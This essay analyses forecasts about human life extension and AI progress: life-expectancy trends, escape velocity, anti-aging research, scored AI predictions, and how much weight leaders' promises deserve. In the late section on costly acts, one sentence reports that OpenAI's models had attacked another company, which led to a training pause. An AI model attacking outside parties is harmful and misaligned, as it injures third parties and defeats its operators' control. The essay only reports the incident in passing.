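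Much of the real increase happened this way. US life expectancy was 47.3 years in 1900 and 68.2 in 1950, according to NCHS's *Life expectancy at birth, age 65, and age 75*, so two thirds of the rise to today's 79.0 came in the first half of the century. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks down the gains in Switzerland by age. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years with each successive birth year. Lower mortality among children under 5 accounted for 0.24 years of that, and lower mortality among people over 60 for 0.11. At that pace, a century of falling mortality among people over 60 would add 11 years to life expectancy.

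Preventing deaths among the young would add little to life expectancy, because about 99 per cent of American newborns now reach 20. Even if nobody died before 65, life expectancy would be 84.7 years, less than six years above its current level.

Amodei concedes most of this. He writes that the last century's gains came mainly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing aging will take different methods. In a footnote, he says he is willing to rely on the statistical trend anyway, because smooth trends in anything complex come from adding up very different components. Kurzweil defends his computing curve similarly. But transistors did the same job as vacuum tubes, only better, whereas vaccinating children is no evidence that anyone can slow aging. Amodei's argument therefore rests on a general faith in scientific progress and on his evidence from animals.

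### The slowdown since 1990

The rise in life expectancy has also slowed. Jay Olshansky, who studies life expectancy at the University of Illinois Chicago, told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted in 1990 that gains would slow early in this century. In 2024 his team published a paper calling radical life extension "implausible" before 2100. They defined radical life extension as life expectancy continuing to rise by about 0.3 years per year.

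Researchers studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site lifespan.io. At current death rates, on average 5.1 per cent of newborn girls and 1.8 per cent of newborn boys would reach 100. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates to fall by 9.5 per cent, close to the 8 per cent that Gompertz's law implies. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3 per cent, so increasing the highest life expectancies may be harder than the law implies.

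Other recent studies have mostly found the same slowdown. Andrade and colleagues used six forecasting methods and found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown came from death rates among children under 5, which had little further to fall. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) found that average gains in life expectancy across 450 regions of Western Europe had roughly halved since the 1990s. In the regions with the longest lives, however, life expectancy was still rising steadily, by about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. This is some evidence against a fixed ceiling just above current levels.

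Researchers who expect longer lives mainly object to the word "implausible". Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation for research on reversing aging, agrees that life expectancy can't rise by much more than a decade without a breakthrough against aging, but says the paper gives no basis for calling such a breakthrough implausible. Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thinks the study is well done but says it describes the recent past. Matt Kaeberlein, another aging researcher, thinks that without changing the aging process, individuals could live to 120 or 130 at most and populations to an average of about 100.

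They have a good point, and Olshansky's team wrote that its limits "are not brick walls". The data show what medicine achieves by treating diseases separately. That evidence counts against Amodei's "on trend" argument, but it can't show whether a drug could slow aging.

### Longevity escape velocity

Some forecasters expect progress so fast that people could postpone death indefinitely. Longevity escape velocity is reached when remaining life expectancy at a given age rises by at least one year for each year that passes. An American aged 65 can now expect to live another 19.7 years. At escape velocity, a person turning 65 next year could expect at least 20.7.

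De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, explains the idea using death rates. An adult's risk of dying rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age. If medicine lowered the risk at every age by slightly more than 8 per cent a year, a person's risk would stay the same as they grew older. De Grey rounds the required fall to 10 per cent a year, about five times the recent rate of decline in cancer deaths.

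Death rates also have to keep falling. US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, and fewer deaths from accidental injuries contributed most to the rise. Those deaths can't keep falling at that rate for decades, and preventing them doesn't slow aging, so the rise doesn't show that the US is more than halfway to escape velocity, a gain of one year of life expectancy per year.

De Grey answers that treatments would arrive in stages. A first generation that added 30 per cent to healthy life would give people about 20 more years, during which scientists could develop the second. He calculated that, with a sustained 10 per cent fall, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. This assumes that researchers can fix each new problem of extreme old age before it kills many people. AI could speed up that work, but nobody can study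 how a 140-year-old body fails until some people are nearly that old.

Kurzweil has pushed back his forecast for escape velocity. In his 2024 book he expected it by 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). In October 2025 he said "roughly 2032", MIT News reports, and a 2026 Ynetnews article gives the same date. De Grey wrote in 2004 that effective rejuvenation treatments for people were at least 25 years away and might take 100. He more recently predicted that the first treatments able to add a few decades of healthy life would arrive in 12 to 15 years, according to Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans*.

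Amodei is more cautious than Kurzweil about escape velocity. He thinks it might follow once people live to 150, but says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

### From worms to people

The best evidence that medicine could change aging comes from animals. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and turtles that live 200 years. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, because restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all extend the longest lives by delaying the diseases of old age.

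The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that anyone can alter a human being to do so. The rat results are more relevant, but even a 50 per cent gain would raise human life expectancy only to about 118, and the gain in humans might be far smaller. De Grey argues that treatments which imitate a restricted diet probably add about the same number of years in every species, not the same percentage. A 50 per cent extension gives a rat that would have lived three years another 18 months, a gain that would be hard even to detect in a person.

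Results in people lag far behind. Blagosklonny wrote in 2021 that doctors had not yet put anti-aging treatments into use. Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* recounts that in 2016 Austad said a trial called TAME was about to start. It was meant to test whether the diabetes drug metformin slows aging. Ten years later, the trial has produced no results.

De Grey doesn't expect drugs of this kind to achieve much, and prefers to repair the damage. He lists seven kinds of damage that build up in cells and tissues, and thinks each needs its own treatment. A body that doctors could keep repairing might last indefinitely, whatever its natural rate of aging. He proposes testing this approach by tripling the remaining lifespan of mice that have lived two thirds of a normal life. In 2004 he thought scientists would probably manage this within ten years if they received about $100 million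 a year, but the experiment has not yet succeeded.

Cellular reprogramming, another attempt at reversal, returns an adult cell to an earlier stage of development. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that it has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. Full reprogramming would leave a heart cell unable to work as one, so researchers try to stop partway, when the cell is younger but still does its job. Several wealthy technology leaders have invested in the wider search for treatments. National Geographic reports that Altman backed Retro Biosciences and that Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, helped found NewLimit.

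*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose writers include a cancer cell biologist, gives reasons to doubt that reprogramming cells can let people live as long as they like. The body's parts depend on one another so closely that changing how they age could do serious harm. A cell that loses too much of its specialized role may also start to grow like a tumor. The safest first human trials would therefore treat one small part of the body, such as the eye. Success there would show that old human tissue can recover some function, but would be weak evidence that reprogramming the whole body is safe or lengthens life.

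AI might help by finding gentler ways to reprogram cells or by choosing combinations of treatments. A few successes with these methods in old mice, and then in human organs, would be direct evidence for Amodei's forecast, unlike a trend in life expectancy. But a study that follows mice until they die takes two or three years no matter how well it is designed, so researchers could run only three or four in sequence in a decade.

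### How would anyone know?

Suppose a drug halved the speed of aging in people who started taking it at 65, so that their risk of death doubled every 16 years. At first they would die at nearly the same rate as other people their age, because the benefit would build up slowly. The table combines the 2024 death rates with the sample-size formula used above for cancer trials.

| Length of trial | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | People needed |
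|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.2 per cent | 6.4 per cent | About 35,500 |
| 10 years | 16.7 per cent | 13.4 per cent | About 3,700 |
| 20 years | 48.0 per cent | 32.1 per cent | About 290 |

A rich company or a government could run the five-year trial to show that such a drug saves lives, but researchers would need decades to learn how long the effect lasts. A 65-year-old who began treatment in 2027 would turn 150 in 2112. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without knowing it yet.

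Biological markers, such as chemicals in the blood that indicate how far a body has aged, could shorten the wait for results. If a marker were reliable, researchers could test a drug for a year and see whether people aged by less than a year. Amodei guesses that such a marker may be the most important thing the field needs. He adds that it must be hard to change without slowing aging itself, unlike gray hair, which people can dye without living longer.

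Researchers would have to check each marker against survival, as with surrogate endpoints in cancer trials. This would probably take several long trials, since a marker that works for one kind of drug may fail for another. AI can already search health records for promising markers, but those records come from people who aged at the normal rate. Kurzweil's proposal to replace human trials with simulated "digital trials" has the same problem, because checking the simulation would require data on people whose aging has slowed, which nobody has.

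In 2000, Austad and Olshansky each staked $150 on whether anyone then alive would reach 150, and each added another $150 in 2016. Austad bet that someone would, which requires much less than Amodei's forecast because one exceptional person would be enough. Three scientists will decide the winner on 1 January 2150.

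## How have earlier forecasts turned out, and what does the record prove?

Nobody can yet check Amodei's forecasts about cancer and aging, but the deadlines for many older forecasts about AI and medicine have passed. Most of the famous ones predicted progress too soon, some by decades. More recently, expert panels and skeptics have underestimated AI, especially in mathematics. The failures of the older forecasts are a good reason to give a leader's promise little weight, but they don't show that the promise is false.

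### Forecasts that came too early

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years | 1985 | Still not true in 2026 |
| Marvin Minsky, in *Life*, magazine, 1970: a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him |
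| A resolution in the US Congress, 1970: the conquest of cancer in time for the country's 200th birthday | 1976 | The cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third |
| IBM and the MD Anderson cancer hospital, 2013: IBM's Watson system will serve the hospital's "mission to eradicate cancer" | No date | The hospital spent $62 million and never put the system into clinical use |
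| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 to 2026 | AI matches radiologists on some scans, but hospitals want more radiologists than ever |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla opened its first small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

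Simon and Minsky were leading AI researchers, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain their mistakes. They had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles that people find hard, and assumed that programs would soon do things people find easier, such as recognizing a face. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Prospect points out that early AI researchers thought chess was a good sign of human-like intelligence, yet the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 was built for chess alone.

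Hinton's forecast was partly about what AI could do and partly about jobs. He said people should stop training radiologists at once. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000. Radiologists spend less than half their time reading images, and cheaper scans may also have led doctors to order more of them. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about office work is also partly about what AI can do and partly about jobs.

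The driverless-car forecasts failed on their dates, but the technology arrived. Waymo now provides 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, and the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in a year, according to Virtual Uncle's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a summary of Stanford's figures. It would have been wrong to conclude in 2020 that Musk's failures showed driverless taxis to be a fantasy, since they were operating within a few years, but anyone who had sold their car in 2019 because of his forecast would have been inconvenienced for a long time.

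The campaign against cancer in the 1970s is the closest precedent for Amodei's forecast. Its supporters compared it to the Moon landing, and some said that only money and willpower were missing. But engineers already knew the physics they needed to reach the Moon, while nobody in 1971 knew what made most cells cancerous. The research eventually led to effective treatments. Doctors can now cure most childhood leukemia, for example. If AI speeds up biology, Amodei could likewise be right about the direction of progress and wrong by decades about the date.

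Watson's failure is weaker evidence about today's AI because Watson was a very different kind of system. In 2018 the news site *STAT* reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson. Doctors had trained it partly on invented patients. The failure still offers a lesson about marketing AI, because IBM advertised what Watson would do for cancer patients years before it had good evidence from real ones.

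### Scoring forecasts in bulk

A list of famous failures is a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember a bold forecast that failed than a dull one that came true. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this bias in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) by collecting every forecast they could find. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts and amateurs gave similar dates, and the forecasts that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

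This suggests that few of these forecasters knew anything useful about the date. However, the pattern doesn't fit current forecasts by company leaders, most of whom say one to five years. They risk embarrassment much sooner than someone whose 20-year forecast can't be checked for most of a career. People who give such short dates may have better information, or they may gain more from attention now than they lose from ridicule later.

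In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a year or two. His supporters often cite the resulting figure of 86 per cent. When Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true, which is still respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and more than half of the ratings were "false". Kurzweil seems to do better over ten years than over twenty, which is a reason for caution about his date of 2045 for the singularity.

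A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate of 48 per cent is much lower than Kurzweil's 86 per cent, but that doesn't show who is the better forecaster, because anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting that computers will get faster. Probabilities would solve this problem, because forecasters could then be scored against each other, and a correct forecast of something everyone expected would earn little credit.

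### AI 2027's report card

*AI 2027* is the easiest of the dramatic forecasts to check because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace in its own scenario. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

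The authors chose to average across categories, which gives 65 per cent. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The authors had also published a faulty graph of coding time horizons. The horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model had implied.

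| Measure | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Most of *AI 2027*'s descriptive predictions held up better than its numerical ones. It predicted agents that sounded impressive but were unreliable and struggled to attract ordinary users, while programmers found them increasingly useful. One of its authors, Kokotajlo, already had a good record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists that forecast's three main errors up to 2025, and in two of them the event happened years earlier than he expected. The post's writer had helped with *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

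The scenario's forecasts for the end of 2026 also have a mixed record. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both apparently passed that revenue, but Anthropic was worth roughly $1.8 trillion when its shares began trading in November, Business Today reports. The scenario's underlying model also implied that by December, AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person 120 hours, or three working weeks. In March, Claude Mythos Preview managed about 3 hours. Even if that figure doubled every four months, it would reach only about 15 hours by December.

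Naam finds a far larger shortfall in real work. He calculates that agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 per cent success, so the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks agents could handle by more than a hundredfold. He acknowledges that the authors had warned of a gap between test tasks and real ones. Yet if METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's research is right, the feedback loop at the center of the scenario is five months ahead of schedule. Both findings could be true, because many short tasks might add up to a large gain in speed, but the 65 per cent figure can't summarize how the scenario is doing.

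The authors' dates have moved in both directions. They pushed the likely arrival of AGI back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), then moved their dates earlier in April, slightly again in August, and sharply in November. AI Futures Project says the April change came partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a single year is a poor basis for planning when a median date can move by several years within twelve months.

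### Forecasts that have just come due

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code within three to six months. The forecaster jessicata, who grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, judged this false "in the relevant sense" and dismissed counting lines as a measure. One reader objected that lines are a natural measure of code. The forecast seems to have failed even by that standard, since Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was about 80 per cent in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Observer reports that an Anthropic manager had put it at "pretty much 100%" in January, so these figures depend heavily on what people count.

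Amodei was still closer than someone who had expected little change. He didn't specify whether he meant all the world's code, and if he meant that, his forecast was much less accurate.

| Forecast, made in 2025 | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| OpenAI: AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met, and exceeded in mathematics |
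| Altman: systems that can figure out novel insights | End of 2026 | Met in mathematics, if human guidance is allowed |
| AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser: models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met on METR's tasks at 50 per cent success, missed at 80 per cent |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open, but unlikely |

The most important of these forecasts is Anthropic's, which the company sent to the US government in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI company with an official date for AGI. Under the forecast, powerful AI must also be able to use every kind of software that people use for digital work. The best agents still fail at about five in six freelance projects, so they would have to improve enormously within a few months for the forecast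 to come true.

jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025. Eight expected too much of AI and one expected too little. One of the eight gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, for a Brier score of 0.36. jessicata warns that the sample isn't representative, because people who make striking predictions about the next twelve months mostly expect a lot to happen.

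### Expecting too little

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who had said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 per cent.

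*The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organizations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs say they have "full confidence" that the proof is correct. This removes much of the earlier doubt about whether the code states and proves the hypothesis. Mathematicians still can't follow the argument, though, because Lean code is hard to read.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the skeptic Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. He compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess because the proof relied on Lean, which checks proofs by computer, and on a library that people had spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing similar. The comparison is too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and legal documents.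 His point that other fields lack this kind of checking is stronger. A forecaster who was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis should expect more from AI in fields where a computer can verify the answer, but has much less reason to change a forecast about clinical trials.

Large panels have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave about a 9 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave about 2 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The institute now thinks its median expert is again underestimating progress.

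Even people who expect rapid progress sometimes underestimate it. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt forecast that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. Since then it has doubled roughly every four months, and at that pace it would pass two working weeks around the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes similar surprise at Claude Opus 4.6, which at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

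A single group of forecasters can also err in both directions. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual figure was 81. The same people predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that overshooting on benchmarks shouldn't lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much.

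Forecasters can also overcorrect. After the Riemann announcement, bettors on one prediction market raised the estimated chance that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50. Even thezvi, who expects superintelligence fairly soon, called this an overreaction. Some correct forecasts also deserve less credit than they seem to. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls saying at a seminar in September 2025 that he would bet on AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis. He was right that AI would be involved, but he didn't say when it would happen.

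### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is one of the few in which a skeptic and an optimist agreed in advance on what would count. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult can do:

- follow a new film and explain its plot
- read a new novel and answer questions about it
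- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours

Two need an expert: writing a sound legal brief, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four would challenge the best people alive:

- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality discoveries
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

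Since only six tasks are in the easier groups, AI must also do at least two of the hardest four.

The latest count of completed tasks is "no more than two", but it is Marcus's own, dates from about July 2026, and may already be too low. Claude's Lean version of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can now do the last task, the mathematical one, though the agreed test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof doesn't count as a Nobel-quality discovery, because the bet allows only "little or no human involvement". GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that it can learn new games. If AI has managed the mathematical task, it still needs to do one of the three creative or scientific tasks and all six easier ones. A panel of judges will decide the bet.

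Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Someone would normally accept these odds only if they thought they had more than a 91 per cent chance of winning (20/22). But both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, and the result decides only who chooses the charities. Brundage therefore loses much less by being wrong than the odds suggest, so his bet is weaker evidence of his confidence.

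### What a promise proves

Suppose a company leader promises a breakthrough within ten years. How much should this change anyone's mind? Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Let p be the chance, before the promise, that the breakthrough really is near. Let a be the chance that the leader would make the promise if it were near, and b the chance that they would make it if it were not. After the promise, the chance that the breakthrough is near becomes

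pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table starts from a chance of 20 per cent. The other numbers are illustrations too.

| Chance of a promise if the breakthrough is near | Chance of a promise if it isn't | Chance that it is near, after the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 30 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 14 per cent |

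In the third row, the leader would almost certainly make the promise whether or not a breakthrough was coming, so hearing it leaves the chance of one at 20 per cent. People who dismiss a forecast because its author has something to sell wrongly assume that the chance falls to zero. The promise would count against the breakthrough, as in the last row, only if leaders were more likely to make promises when they had nothing coming. That could happen if companies published data when they had real results and made promises when they didn't. But a critic would have to show that companies do this, not just point to a motive.

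Earlier failures matter mainly because they raise b, the chance that people make such forecasts even when the technology isn't near. Simon, IBM and Musk all promised things that weren't near, so people in their position evidently do this fairly often. A long series of failures can also lower p, the initial estimate of the chance that the technology is near. If enthusiasts have said "next year" nine times and been wrong every time, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success next year at 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The rule uses only the count, so direct evidence, such as driverless taxis already carrying passengers, should override it.

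A series of failed forecasts can't show that the event will never happen, because anyone who keeps predicting something too early will be wrong every time until it happens. Past failures are important for judging how much to trust a forecaster, though they are weak evidence about the technology. thezvi therefore goes too far in writing that they "are not what is important".

### Who gains from being believed?

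Amodei promised the end of four diseases in a video meant to sell shares, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. That motive made the promise more likely whether or not cures are near, so the video deserves very little weight as evidence. The motive doesn't fully explain the basic forecast, which Amodei had made two years earlier, when Anthropic had no shares to sell to the public. It better explains why he left out the condition that powerful AI must come first. He also had some legal reason to be cautious. US law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits but excludes those made in connection with a first sale of shares, though it would be hard to prove that Amodei didn't believe a prediction about 2036.

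Statements against the speaker's interest are better evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that in August, weeks before the expected sale, Amodei said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't delivered. A leader whose company had already produced major cures would hardly say this, so the remark is good evidence that there were none by then, but it isn't evidence about the next ten years.

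The same test applies to the drug companies. Their executives would have good reason to deny that AI could replace much of what the companies do even if it could, so their bare denials are nearly as uninformative as Amodei's promise. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly has mixed interests, since his company gives its employees access to Claude through a partnership with Anthropic, CBS News reports. But anyone can check what the executives say about the length and failure rate of trials without relying on their word.

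Critics of AI also have an audience to please. On the day of the Riemann announcement, a woman who described herself as a physics graduate student claimed to have found a possibly fatal flaw in the proof, and accounts with large followings spread the claim. She kept insisting on it after the Lean organizations had confirmed the proof. Singal describes her claims as "catnip to certain AI skeptics". On the other side, Andrew Granville, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, linked the timing of the announcement to Anthropic's share price, and Alpöge denied it, according to the news site BAQ.KZ, citing *Nature*. The reason for the timing doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, because a computer can check every step.

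Prospect argues that journalists give too much weight to people who build AI and too little to outside experts on minds and society. Insiders know some things that outsiders can't, such as how unreleased models perform. This makes their forecasts more reliable about the next model than about hospitals, labor markets or the human body.

### Acts that cost something

Actions can be better evidence of what people believe than words, because insincere people are less willing to make sacrifices. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported, even though every week of delay helped its rivals. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance before the pause that OpenAI's leaders sincerely expected dangerously powerful AI soon. If they would order such a pause 30 per cent of the time when sincere and 5 per cent of the time when not, the pause raises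 the chance that they are sincere to about 86 per cent.

The 5 per cent may be too low, because OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, which gave even leaders who thought talk of superintelligence was nonsense legal and political reasons to stop for a while. If such leaders would have paused 20 per cent of the time, a pause raises the chance that leaders are sincere to only 60 per cent. Legal and political pressure less easily explains why an individual would give up money. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV.

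But sincere people can be wrong. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that a breakthrough is near, and that 90 per cent of insiders would sincerely believe in it if it were near and 70 per cent if it weren't. Being certain that an insider is sincere then raises the chance only to 24 per cent. A larger rise would require insiders to be better at telling the two situations apart, and their record on this is poor. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and few people doubt that he means what he says. But he was presumably just as sincere in 2016, when he mistakenly said that people should stop training radiologists.
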